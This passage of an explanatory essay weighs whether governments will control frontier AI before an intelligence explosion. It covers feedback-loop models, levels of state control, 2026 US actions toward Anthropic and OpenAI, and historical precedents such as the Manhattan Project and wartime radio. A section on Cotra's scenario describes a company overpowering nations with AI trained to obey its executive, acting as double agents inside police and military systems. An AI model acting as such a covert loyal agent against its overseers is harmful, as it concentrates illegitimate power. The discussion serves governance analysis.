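# Whether states will take control of advanced AI before an intelligence explosion

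## The prediction and what would count as state control

Private companies build most of the world's most capable AI systems. In the United States, the leading ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and their executives mostly decide what to train, when to release it and to whom. AI governance researchers have long disagreed about whether governments will keep leaving these decisions to companies. The question matters most for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, because whoever directs it might hold more power than any company or country has held before.

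In an August 2021 online essay, *The Governance Problem and the "Pretty Good" X-Risk*, the AI governance writer Zach Stein-Perlman wrote, "Superintelligence will probably be controlled by a state or a group of states." Stein-Perlman added that popular appreciation of AI would make this more likely, as would the arrival of "legibly powerful" AI (systems whose importance a non-specialist can see) before the intelligence explosion.

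The essay was mainly about whether the people in charge of a superintelligence would want good things from it, and state control was a premise. The wording of that premise varies. In one passage Stein-Perlman called state control "very likely", added "a new international organization" to the possible controllers, and expected states to "nationalize or oversee promising projects". Oversight is much weaker than nationalization, so whether the prediction comes true may depend on whether oversight counts as state control.

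A commenter, MaxRa, asked whether technology companies might keep their independence. MaxRa suggested that they could bargain with several countries over where to put their headquarters, spread themselves across continents, or build systems that look too narrow to be worth seizing. Stein-Perlman was skeptical because states can seize property in their territory. A company would need a government to bind itself by law not to do so, and neither the United States nor China seemed likely to do that. Stein-Perlman also expected political elites to recognize AI's importance and act within "a few years", which would be years before an intelligence explosion.

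Stein-Perlman has since marked the essay "No longer endorsed" without giving a reason. The label may reflect a change of mind about state control, the essay's moral argument, or both. The prediction is still specific enough to compare with events.

### What an intelligence explosion is

People do AI research with increasing help from AI. They think up training methods, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do most of that work, so that capability rises far faster than before. Suppose a company trains a model that can replace its own researchers. It runs many thousands of copies, which find better algorithms, and uses those algorithms to train a model that is smarter, cheaper to run, or both. Within a few months the company has a larger and better research staff, which it sets to the same task. *Preparing for the Intelligence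 Explosion* (2025), a paper from the Oxford research institute Forethought, calls this a software feedback loop, because it can continue without new chips or power stations.

The loop can also produce a burst of progress that slows from the start, as when the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of its successor, but that successor achieves only a 1.5-fold improvement in the next. In a simple model, software performance is proportional to *R^r*, where *R* is all the research effort spent so far. When AI systems supply the effort, *R* grows at a rate proportional to their performance, so *dR/dt* is proportional to *R^r*. Each doubling of *R* then takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the last. Progress therefore slows if *r* is below 1 and accelerates if *r* is above 1, until it hits some other limit. For example, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last if *r* is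 0.5, and about 71% as long if *r* is 1.5.

Whether the real value is above or below 1 is an empirical question, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the chance of accelerating progress at roughly even. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, estimated in March 2025 that the most likely result was three years of AI progress in one year, with ten years' worth possible, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. Evidence for such figures comes largely from the returns to past algorithmic research by people. It is weaker evidence of how thousands of AI researchers would fare sharing a fixed supply of computers for their experiments.

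Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, argues that control just before an intelligence explosion settles who holds power after it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) If developers can get an AI to do what they intend, somebody must choose those intentions, and by default that is whoever governs the project. If AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, the same people direct a system that could automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other militaries and stop anyone else from building a rival. They would also decide whether to hand power back to others.

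The argument weakens as the explosion gets slower, smaller or more widely shared. If a competitor is two months behind and progress is gradual, being in charge at the start matters much less. Forethought also considers a private company the least likely kind of project to end up ruling, because its government starts with far more hard power, can watch what the company does, and can take it over by force. That is a reason to expect state control eventually, but the state may not act early enough, since government procedures do not speed up along with the technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the historical pace. It also argues that some arrangements, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

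### What it means to appreciate AI

"Popularly appreciated" could mean that people know about AI and use it, that they worry about it, or that they believe it will decide the balance of power between people, companies and states. Polls often measure familiarity or worry, and neither gives a government much reason to take charge of a frontier AI company, one of the few that build the most capable systems. Hundreds of millions of people can use a product without wanting the state to run it. Worried people do make demands of politicians, but many of those demands are for ordinary regulation. Stein-Perlman predicted in the comments that American debate would dwell on "prosaic issues like privacy and the future of work".

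The prediction depends on governments believing that AI decides national power. A government that believes this has a motive to control AI even when the products are popular and nobody has been hurt. Leaders have expressed this belief for some time. Vladimir Putin has said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, a remark that The Millennium Project, a futures research group, cited in a submission to the United Nations. A milder version appears in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It states that "Advanced AI capabilities make our Nation stronger" and refers to "global AI dominance". Yet the same order praises American companies for innovating without burdensome regulation. An official can believe that AI decides national power and still conclude that the state should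 not interfere.

It is also unclear who has to hold the belief. The essay's conclusion refers to popular appreciation, while Stein-Perlman bases the argument on political elites in a reply to MaxRa. Officials can issue a secret order without a public mandate, but nationalizing a large company would be much harder without one.

Legible power is a separate condition from appreciation because it concerns what AI has demonstrably done, not what people believe. A minister may see no significance in even an enormous capability. Stein-Perlman thought the United States might have a "Sputnik moment", in which one demonstration convinces everyone at once.

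### A ladder of control

For testing the prediction, control means effective power to decide whether a frontier system is trained, who holds it, who may use it and for what. This power has five levels: visibility, release authority, command over use, custody and ownership. States can acquire parts of it separately and need not move through the levels in order.

Visibility means the state learns what companies are building, through reporting and testing. Trump's June order told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their hacking abilities. The order expressly does not authorize any mandatory licensing, but the government may have gone further in practice. The White House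 finalized the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) was describing a de facto licensing system. Companies may treat a voluntary test as a permit if they expect trouble for releasing a model against official wishes.

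Release authority is the power to permit, delay, restrict or withdraw a model. On June 12, 2026, the US government used export control law to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic disputed the government's reasons but shut the models off for everyone to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. When a company obeys an order it disagrees with, that is better evidence of state control than cooperative agreements are.

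A state has command over use when it decides who can use the models or for what purposes. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that in July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The German broadcaster DW used milder language for OpenAI's case, reporting that officials "asked" the company to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. In both accounts the government was choosing who could use the models, and choosing what those users could do with them would be a further step.

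A state has custody of a model when it holds a working copy on machines it controls. The US nuclear security agency announced that OpenAI's reasoning models began running in August 2025 on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory (NNSA, 2025). The laboratory identified the model as o3 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Custody lets the state use a model without its maker seeing how, but gives it no control over the maker's next model. When models improve every few months, a copy soon becomes outdated.

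Ownership can mean anything from a few shares to a state-run laboratory. The nearest American example so far is the US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares, a 9.9% stake, for $8.9 billion, paying with grants it had already awarded to the company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a scenario at the other extreme, in which the US government brings AGI development under its direct control.

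The Intel purchase also shows how a state can own shares in a company without controlling it. Shareholders can have influence through votes, board seats and access to information, but a state can give these up by contract. The US government took no board seat and no governance or information rights, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had no intention of meddling in the business, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). The government may still have some influence. It can buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories, which discourages a sale, and analysts quoted by OPB wondered whether companies would order Intel chips to please the president.

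Governments can control a company through law without owning shares in it. Their powers to restrict exports, requisition property or prosecute executives apply to every company within their reach, whoever owns it. The government needed no stake in Anthropic to take two models away from their users within hours. Control can also come gradually. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes a scenario in which officials quietly visit each laboratory and stay involved until they choose to take formal charge. Other writers use the term "soft nationalization" for a build-up of separate measures.

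None of these American examples gave the state power over whether a company trains a model. This is a serious gap for the prediction, because an intelligence explosion would begin inside a company, with unreleased models working on their successors. Authority over releases does not cover a model that the company never releases, and neither does the 30-day testing window in Trump's order, which is counted back from a planned release to outside partners. The June directive did have some effect inside Anthropic, since it covered the company's own foreign employees, but it governed access to two finished models, not the training of new ones.

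### One state, rival states and joint control

Stein-Perlman's phrase "a state or a group of states" covers very different situations. One government might control the leading project and keep everyone else out. Rival governments, such as the United States and China, might each control the companies in their own country, with neither able to stop the other. Or a group of governments might run a project together under agreed rules for making decisions.

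A group acts jointly, rather than as a set of rivals, if a common decision binds all its members. One aim in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* is to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence. In its note on world government, Forethought favors a coalition of democracies with fixed, weighted votes, under an interim agreement that expires after some years. Joint control can also end if the group gives each member its own copy of the AI, a case Stein-Perlman's essay mentions, because the partners would become potential rivals again. Conversely, a country outside the leading project might threaten war or cut off essential chipmaking parts until it gets a copy of the model.

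### What would make the prediction true, partly true or false

The prediction is true if, by the time AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, states can decide whether the leading models are trained, who holds them, and who uses them and for what, and can enforce those decisions on an unwilling company, whether or not they own it. It would also be true if rival governments each commanded the companies in their own country, because states would then hold the power that companies hold now, even though no one would yet know which state would prevail.

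The prediction is partly true if states control release and outside use while companies still decide what to train and how to use it internally. It is also partly true if one leading country takes control and another leaves its companies free, or if governments step in only after the intelligence explosion has begun. In that last case, a state might well control superintelligence, as Stein-Perlman expected, but without the years of warning predicted in the essay.

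The prediction is false if companies make the main decisions throughout an intelligence explosion, while governments only receive test results, hold passive shares or run last year's models on classified computers. The prediction doesn't apply if nobody controls the superintelligence, because Stein-Perlman was writing about AI that does what its controllers want.

The claim about the two conditions needs its own test, because states could take control for unrelated reasons, such as a quarrel with one company or a trade dispute. The claim gains support if governments take more control soon after a striking demonstration of AI's power and officials cite that power as their reason. If officials come to believe that AI will determine the balance of power but still leave training to the companies, the claim is weakened.

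## Arguments that states will take control, and the replies

The main arguments for Stein-Perlman's prediction share the assumption that a government will want to control AI once it sees how powerful AI has become. They differ on whether it would gain control through force, quiet supervision, an accumulation of small measures or command of the chip supply.

### Superior force

The argument from superior force, which Forethought makes in its note on world government, has four premises. The state has far more physical force than a company on its territory, and it can find out what the company is doing. The state will want control once the company becomes powerful enough to rival it, and it can act before the company can resist. If all four are true, the company stays independent only until the state recognizes how powerful it is.

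The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage quoted in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (Carrigan 2023). Bostrom thought that intelligence agencies were not searching hard for promising AI projects, presumably because almost everyone believed superintelligence was far off. If prestigious scientists came to think it might be near, the agencies would probably start to monitor the people working on it. A government could then promptly nationalize any project that made enough progress. Because this last claim is only about what governments could do, it does not establish that they will take control.

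Bostrom expected monitoring to be easiest if a government wanted only to follow the leading project, since it could watch the few groups with the most resources. He thought preventing all such work would be much harder, because AI research required only a personal computer. Frontier AI has since become far easier to locate because it takes enormous amounts of computing power, energy and money. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal names just three companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as the largest sources of AI innovation. Officials can count a company's data centers from satellite photographs, but they need access to its staff, records or models to learn whether AI systems have started doing its research.

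Carrigan finds Bostrom's passage politically naive, partly because it assumes that technology companies do not already have close ties to national security agencies. Those ties should make monitoring easier, but they may also give companies influence over the agencies that watch them.

The argument gained attention in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for certain purposes. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* that a state's power rests on its ability to coerce others. If a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, he wrote in a passage quoted by Gruber (2026), the United States "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company." The economist Noah Smith also saw the conflict as inevitable, arguing in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate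 it like one?* that a nation-state must have a monopoly on the use of force. Wiblin, who replied to Anthropic's critics, summarized a blunter version of the argument, in which the state will always crush a developer that sets conditions on the use of something so powerful.

These writers say more about why a state would act than about when. Thompson's comparison applies only to the extent that AI is as consequential as nuclear weapons, and officials would have to believe this early enough. Wanting to destroy a company is also different from wanting to run it. A government that destroyed its leading developer might give a foreign developer the lead.

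In a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered a hypothetical team with a budget of $1 billion. He noted that if the team became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at 10,000 times it would still have only a modest share of world output. He therefore thought that an economically dominant company was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to steal the world's resources and get away with it. The starting point is now higher, since US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to Segal. The American industry as a whole would need about a 90-fold gain to reach the $10 trillion implied by the team's 10,000-fold gain.

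Christiano made an exception for sudden change. If the ability to do AI research suddenly became the world's most valuable resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes how an intelligence explosion might produce such a jump. The leading companies have been within a few months of each other, but that gap becomes a much larger lead in capability once AI speeds up AI research. At ten times the usual pace, for example, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of ordinary progress. The police and the military might then depend on the leading company's AI to protect them from that same AI. If the company had trained it to obey the chief executive, the government would in effect be employing foreign double agents. Or the company could keep its best model to itself and use it to develop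 weapons that threaten the US military.

A commenter, Linch, replied that partial or full nationalization is much more likely, with the executive branch controlling releases and even the values that developers train into their models. Forethought likewise expects a government to step in if a private company leads, though hastily. Cotra's scenario requires both a fast explosion and a government that has held back until then. The scenario seriously challenges the premise that the state can act in time, but it doesn't undermine the claim that the state has the advantage now.

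Companies might also prepare for a confrontation by making themselves harder to seize, as Bostrom (2025) proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. They could move some data centers and model files abroad, hold intellectual property through overseas companies, and install remote switches in US data centers. Under one design, the computers would stop unless enough foreign governments kept sending a coded signal. A government that noticed these preparations could forbid them, so they would work best if companies made them before officials took AI seriously.

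Anthropic's compliance with the June 2026 order it disputed is evidence that the state's superior force can still make an AI company obey. Regular government access to unreleased models would support the premise about monitoring. The argument would look much weaker if the government learned of a major advance months late, or if the military came to rely on a model that it could neither inspect nor replace.

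### Security incentives

A government that doesn't fear its own companies may still fear what a rival state could do with advanced AI. On this view, states tend to take control of technologies that can change the balance of power, as they did with nuclear weapons, though the US government failed to contain cryptography. Advanced AI can also change the balance of power, and evidence of its importance will build up before AGI arrives. National security officials will notice that evidence sooner than most politicians because their job is to watch for such shifts. So the state will probably act while it still can.

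Control of this kind could start without any new law, through the quiet visits to laboratories described earlier. The officials ask only to follow the company's progress, and mention that nobody wants a public fight involving Congress or the president. The company has good reason to agree, because US export law covers many technologies with military uses, and refusing might put it in court against a government that says national security is at stake. Over time the officials learn who the most important researchers are and how close the company is to AGI. Once they judge that it is close, they can ask for an executive order or a new law, and they already have a good idea of what it should contain.

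The early steps in this scenario are more plausible than the last one. Visiting officials see mostly what the company shows them, and watching gives them no authority over training. Someone senior in government still has to decide to move from monitoring to control. Monitoring might even delay that decision if officials come to believe they know enough.

Espionage gives officials a more immediate reason to act. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes frontier AI research as vulnerable to theft and sabotage, and asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. It also points to growing calls for government involvement, including one from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for an AI program on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Companies may be unable to protect themselves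 from determined foreign governments without official help, according to a RAND Corporation report cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. Such help can give the state considerable power. If the state vets researchers and supplies secure buildings, it influences who works on a model and where the model runs. But it can provide this security without deciding what a laboratory trains.

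The American defense industry shows how much control a state can have over companies it does not own. Bostrom notes that the government is the main buyer of their products, issues security clearances, restricts what they share with foreigners and stations its own employees in their facilities. It can also order companies to give its contracts priority. AI companies, however, get most of their money from investors and private customers. Segal puts the US government's spending on nondefense AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, a small fraction of private investment. The government can therefore threaten AI companies more easily than it can direct them as a customer.

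Security concerns will probably lead states to demand access to the best models and protection against theft. The argument that states will also take control of training is weaker, since a government might be satisfied with a secure copy of each model. It would become stronger if officials began to block or order training runs in response to a rival state's actions.

### Gradual escalation

Soft nationalization could give a state control of AI without any single dramatic decision. Proponents assume that security worries will grow as AI improves. For almost every worry, the government can choose a measure that is cheaper and less disruptive than taking over a company. If it keeps adding such measures, it may eventually control frontier AI while the companies remain private. Proponents have listed thirteen sets of measures in four broad groups.

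| Group | Examples | Power over training |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Permanent government liaisons, inspections, board seats, approval of senior appointments | Indirect, unless officials can overrule managers |
| Operations | Mandatory reports, developer licenses, advance approval of large training runs, limits on customers and uses | Direct if a license or approval covers training |
| Security | Clearances for researchers, secrecy rules, cybersecurity standards, an emergency off switch | Mostly over who does the work and who sees the results |
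| Finance | Minority stakes, special shares with veto rights, majority ownership, profit limits | Anything from none to complete |

The US government has used some of the stronger measures on ordinary companies. In 2008 it took control of the mortgage firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and in 2009 it became the majority owner of General Motors. Both were responses to a financial crisis, and they show that the government will override private owners when it considers the alternative worse.

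Proponents of this view give several reasons to doubt hard nationalization. Google, Microsoft and Meta are each worth more than $1 trillion, so buying them is hardly practical. Taking over only their AI laboratories would cost less, but the companies have built those laboratories into the rest of their business. American policymakers also tend to believe that private competition produces faster innovation than state management does.

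Critics reply that these reasons treat AI as a normal industry. A government convinced that superintelligence was near and would determine the country's future would probably find ways around the legal and financial problems. Proponents answer that the government may not need ownership, because it cares more about controlling matters such as hacking, weapons and access by China than ordinary commercial uses. They also expect officials to take perhaps three to five years to become as concerned as AI safety researchers, and to try many smaller measures in the meantime.

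The companies' size could stop being an obstacle for reasons unrelated to AI's power. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that the government should convert the two companies into national laboratories if they fail financially. A collapse in their value would make them much cheaper to buy. State control would then come about in an unexpected way, because investors would be abandoning the companies at about the time officials were predicted to recognize their importance.

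Free-market ideology still has influence. On June 8, 2026, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. Four days later, the government issued the order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The Trump administration had already bought its stake in Intel. A general preference for free markets has evidently not prevented particular interventions, though it may explain why officials present them as exceptions.

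The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that state control will escalate in stages. The government first requires information and tests, then requires permission for some training, releases and customers. Next it brings AI companies into military and intelligence work, with secret development programs and priority access to chips and electricity. The government considers hard nationalization only if these steps fail or a crisis occurs. A takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, intellectual property and the constitution, so the essay argues that private ownership under heavy state supervision is more likely.

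According to the essay, state control could also come sooner if a model crossed a widely recognized danger threshold, the military came to depend on frontier AI, the government discovered a major training run too late, or China made a breakthrough. The possibility of a late discovery complicates the objection that officials will not notice in time, because one embarrassing surprise could lead them to demand much closer monitoring. That would help only if the surprise came before an intelligence explosion.

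So far, American behavior fits gradual escalation better than a sudden takeover. The argument's weakest premise is that the measures will keep accumulating until they cover training. Governments can also retreat, as Washington did when it lifted the June controls on Anthropic after 18 days. It would be strong evidence for the argument if a requirement to get approval for large training runs stayed in force after the crisis that prompted it. Repeated emergency orders that expire without restricting training would count against it.

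### Control through computing power

A state might stop private companies from training frontier models without seizing any company. Frontier training requires huge numbers of specialized chips. If the government directed enough of those chips to a central project, nobody else could train a competing model. The companies would still exist and could sell their older products, but the state would control frontier development.

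*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* discusses a possible legal basis for such a project in the Defense Production Act, a 1950 national defense law. The act allows the president to make companies accept defense contracts and to control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. Together these powers might amount to a ban on frontier training outside the project. The author, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, cautions that lawyers and policy experts dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

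The United States has more opportunity to try this than any other country. In May 2025, it had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of large-scale AI computing, and China had 15%, according to Segal. But most American capacity already belongs to companies. If the total stock of chips doubled every year and the project took every new one, private companies would still have half the total after one year and a quarter after two. To act faster, the government would have to commandeer data centers already in use, which would look much more like seizure.

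That delay is a serious problem because a company might start a software feedback loop on its existing computers before the government finished building its project. Controlling new chips would help the government most if the explosion were several years away or needed much more computing power.

Bostrom doubts that any international AI project feasible today would be large enough to gain a commanding lead, even though it could use a significant share of the world's chips and talent. It would need to come with a ban on competing projects. Bostrom notes that the United States could require a license to develop AGI and give one only to a chosen company. Such a law would give the state direct control over training, and the state could enforce it through the chip supply.

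An order reserving existing data centers for government training would be good evidence for this route, but a government cluster running alongside larger private ones would not.

### Whether officials will understand in time

Every route above depends on officials recognizing AI's importance before an intelligence explosion. Segal writes that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do, so a dramatic breakthrough could catch governments unprepared. Companies run the experiments, see the results first and choose how to describe them. Even well-informed officials might act too slowly. Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to fall behind in a fast intelligence explosion. He suggests regular meetings between companies and a dedicated government task force, or government representatives inside the companies.

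But officials can recognize that a technology matters without understanding how it works. Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities, and gave it only to selected organizations. The Cairo Review points out that a company that does this has already accepted the main premise behind state control, which is that some AI capabilities are too consequential to be treated as ordinary products. The warning was also harder for officials to dismiss because it came from the developer.

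Hacking is unusually easy to demonstrate, however. Officials can see that an AI has broken into a computer, but progress in automating AI research may appear only as better training methods and faster experiments inside a company. Trump's June order reflects this difference by selecting models for government testing based on their hacking abilities. A government could therefore be alert to AI's military uses and still miss the start of an intelligence explosion. Rules requiring companies to report how much of their AI research is automated would suggest that officials had understood the problem. The objection would remain strong if governments acted only on displays of hacking or weapons knowledge.

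### Company influence over the state

Another objection is that even if officials understand AI, they will not impose their wishes on the companies. According to Bostrom, defense contractors have protected themselves from excessive state control by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in important political districts. AI companies might do the same, and could argue that any restriction would help China. Bostrom also suggests selling shares widely, including to political and economic elites, who would then lose money if the government seized the company.

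Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* suggests that a state stake of 1%, 2% or 5% might serve companies as political insurance. They could keep making the decisions while telling voters that the public was sharing in the profits. The essay warns that bad nationalization could protect favored firms and lead to secret bargains between companies and the state. Such an arrangement might look like state control from outside even when the companies were getting most of what they wanted.

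This influence has limits. Bostrom thinks AI companies may be more exposed to nationalization than defense contractors are, because they could make enormous profits while employing relatively few people. Voters may also blame them for job losses. The companies' interests also conflict, since a restriction that hurts one developer may help another.

Companies have substantial influence over the state if they repeatedly defeat or rewrite rules that officials badly want, but the state is in charge if they lobby hard, lose and comply.

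### Losing the researchers

Even if a state can seize an AI company, it might not be able to keep the company at the frontier. Researchers could resign, refuse military work or move abroad, and the remaining staff might have to spend more time satisfying officials. The Cairo Review raises this danger for China, where a nationalized laboratory could fall behind despite privileged access to state computers.

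The risk that researchers will quit applies mainly to hard nationalization. A government that leaves managers and salaries in place gives researchers less reason to leave, which is one advantage of gradual control. The government could also restrict researchers' travel or their freedom to work for foreign companies, though this might make them more resentful.

Staff should also matter less as AI does more of the research. By the start of an intelligence explosion, a state that had the models and the computers would have most of the research workforce. It would still need some skilled people to direct the models and check their work, but perhaps far fewer than today. An early takeover therefore puts the state's own technical position at risk. A later one is more attractive, but by then the company may be best able to resist. Mass resignations after a state intervention would support the objection.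 A government team that improved a frontier model without its original developers would be strong evidence against it.

### Rivalry between states

Competition with China gives the US government reasons both to control American AI companies and to leave them alone. Segal warns that government overreach could slow innovation and make foreign partners distrust American technology. The Cairo Review adds that unpredictable interventions could make open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive to customers. Officials may decide that keeping a technical lead matters more than controlling the companies.

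The same concern could instead lead officials to start a state project if they thought it would be faster. The government could combine companies' chips and researchers, speed up the construction of power stations and waive rules that slow private developers. But it might prefer to work through private companies if it feared that a rival would sabotage an openly declared national project.

If American companies become part of the US national security system, China has more reason to bring its own companies closer to the state, and Washington may then respond in kind. The Cairo Review describes this as a source of pressure toward state control in both countries. But the pressure may take years to outweigh the governments' fear that state control would slow AI development, and may do so only when one side believes it is falling behind.

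Rivalry with China therefore supports the prediction only if the desire for security leads officials to take control, as when they cite China to justify merging companies or taking charge of their data centers. If they cite China when they exempt companies from approval of training runs, they care more about speed.

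## How states treated earlier powerful technologies

Arguments for state control often rest on the example of nuclear weapons, which the US government built in secret and then monopolized by law. Other cases went differently. The US Navy ran the country's radio stations during the First World War but failed to keep them afterward. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, spent decades trying to stop strong encryption from spreading. The table compares five cases by who developed the technology, when officials and the public grasped its importance, what the state did, and how long that took.

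| Case | Developers | When people grasped its importance | What the state did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | University scientists, then the US government | A few officials from 1939, the public in August 1945 | Ran a secret project, then created a legal monopoly | Three years from Einstein's letter to the Army's project |
| Radio | Private companies, led by Marconi | Governments by 1903 | Took control in wartime, gave it up in 1920 | One day after declaring war, under a 1912 law |
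| Railroads | Private companies | Decades before 1917 | Took control in wartime, gave it up in 1920 | Almost nine months after declaring war |
| Steel | Private companies | Decades before 1952 | Seized the mills, then lost in court | Hours to seize them, 55 days to lose them |
| Cryptography | Government agencies, then universities and companies | The NSA from the start, a wider public by the 1990s | Restricted research, products and exports | About 24 years until it gave up most export limits |

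### The atomic bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a much lighter element, among the products. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released a great deal of energy, a process they called fission. By the spring of 1939, physicists in Paris and New York had shown that fission also releases spare neutrons, which could split more nuclei in a chain reaction. The scientists published these results in ordinary journals, where any government could read them.

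The physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, so he drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. The letter, dated August 2, 1939, described the possibility of extremely powerful bombs and noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The economist Alexander Sachs delivered it on October 11. Roosevelt set up an advisory committee, which met on October 21 and obtained $6,000 for experiments.

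The effort stayed small for two years. It grew after a committee of British scientists concluded in mid-1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible and might be ready in time to affect the war. Roosevelt approved a much larger research program that October. In June 1942 he approved a plan for the Army to build the production plants, and in August the Army created the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the Manhattan Project its name. The project eventually cost about $2 billion and employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak.

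Private companies did much of the work on the first atomic bombs. DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. But the US government owned the plant and the plutonium and decided how to use them. It did not have to take over a private bomb program, because no private investor had started one.

Very few people, even in Congress, knew what the Manhattan Project's money was for. Harry Truman got his first full briefing on April 25, 1945, almost two weeks after becoming president. The public found out on August 6, when Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. By then the project had been under Army control for three years.

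This reverses the order in Stein-Perlman's prediction, in which popular appreciation makes state control more likely. It fits better with Stein-Perlman's reply to MaxRa, in which political elites are the ones who need to understand. State control did not even require the technology's power to be evident. When Roosevelt committed the Army to the project, nobody had yet produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, let alone an explosion. He acted on the calculations of scientists he trusted and on the fear that Germany might be ahead.

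Hiroshima influenced later atomic policy. Truman asked Congress for a law on atomic energy in October 1945, and the main dispute was over whether soldiers or civilians should run the program. He signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on August 1, just under a year after the bombing. One of its stated aims was government control of "the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material", the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the plants and the material. The president could direct it to deliver weapons to the armed forces, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, failed.

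Congress later loosened the monopoly. It significantly rewrote the law in 1954, as National Academies Press' *The McMahon Act* notes. Private companies could then own and run reactors under government licenses, while the state kept the weapons. The state could separate reactors from weapons because a power station and a bomb are different objects. A frontier AI model is harder to divide this way, since the same model can write business software and find ways to break into a foreign network.

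### Radio and railroads in the First World War

Radio is a closer parallel to AI in that private companies had built the industry before the state tried to take it over. By 1912 the only important radio operating company left in the United States was a subsidiary of the British firm Marconi (Howeth, 1963, *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*). American officials feared that Britain, which already dominated undersea telegraph cables, would dominate radio too. The Navy also complained of interference from commercial stations. A 1912 law let the president close stations or take them over "in time of war or public peril or disaster."

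*Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson* (March 30, 1917) urged that the government operate all privately owned radio stations of military use. Congress declared war on Germany on April 6. Wilson signed *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917) the same day, citing the 1912 law, and the Navy took control the next day. It took control of 59 stations, according to a footnote to *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to Congress*. The government could move this quickly because Congress had already granted the power and the Navy already had its own radio stations and operators.

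Daniels wanted to keep the stations after the war. He had already backed Congressman Joshua Alexander's bill to expand government control of radio and had asked Congress to buy every commercial station within two years. Marconi and many radio engineers opposed the bill, arguing that government competition would stifle invention. The bill was still in committee when the war began.

The Navy then used the war to get much of what Congress had not approved. It bought the Federal Telegraph Company's stations and Marconi's coastal stations, and persuaded the government's Shipping Board to buy the radio sets on American seagoing ships. When hearings resumed in December 1918, Daniels asked Congress to make the Navy's control permanent. Naval officials argued that a practical monopoly would prevent interference with messages to the fleet and help the country carry out international agreements, according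 to a newspaper report of the time, *Radio Control By Government Urged in Bill*.

Congressman Edmonds of Pennsylvania accused Daniels of spending government money on the stations after the committee had refused to approve their purchase. The Republicans, who favored private industry, had also just won both houses of Congress. On January 16, 1919, the committee unanimously shelved the bill. In July, Wilson agreed to return the remaining private stations to their owners on March 1, 1920.

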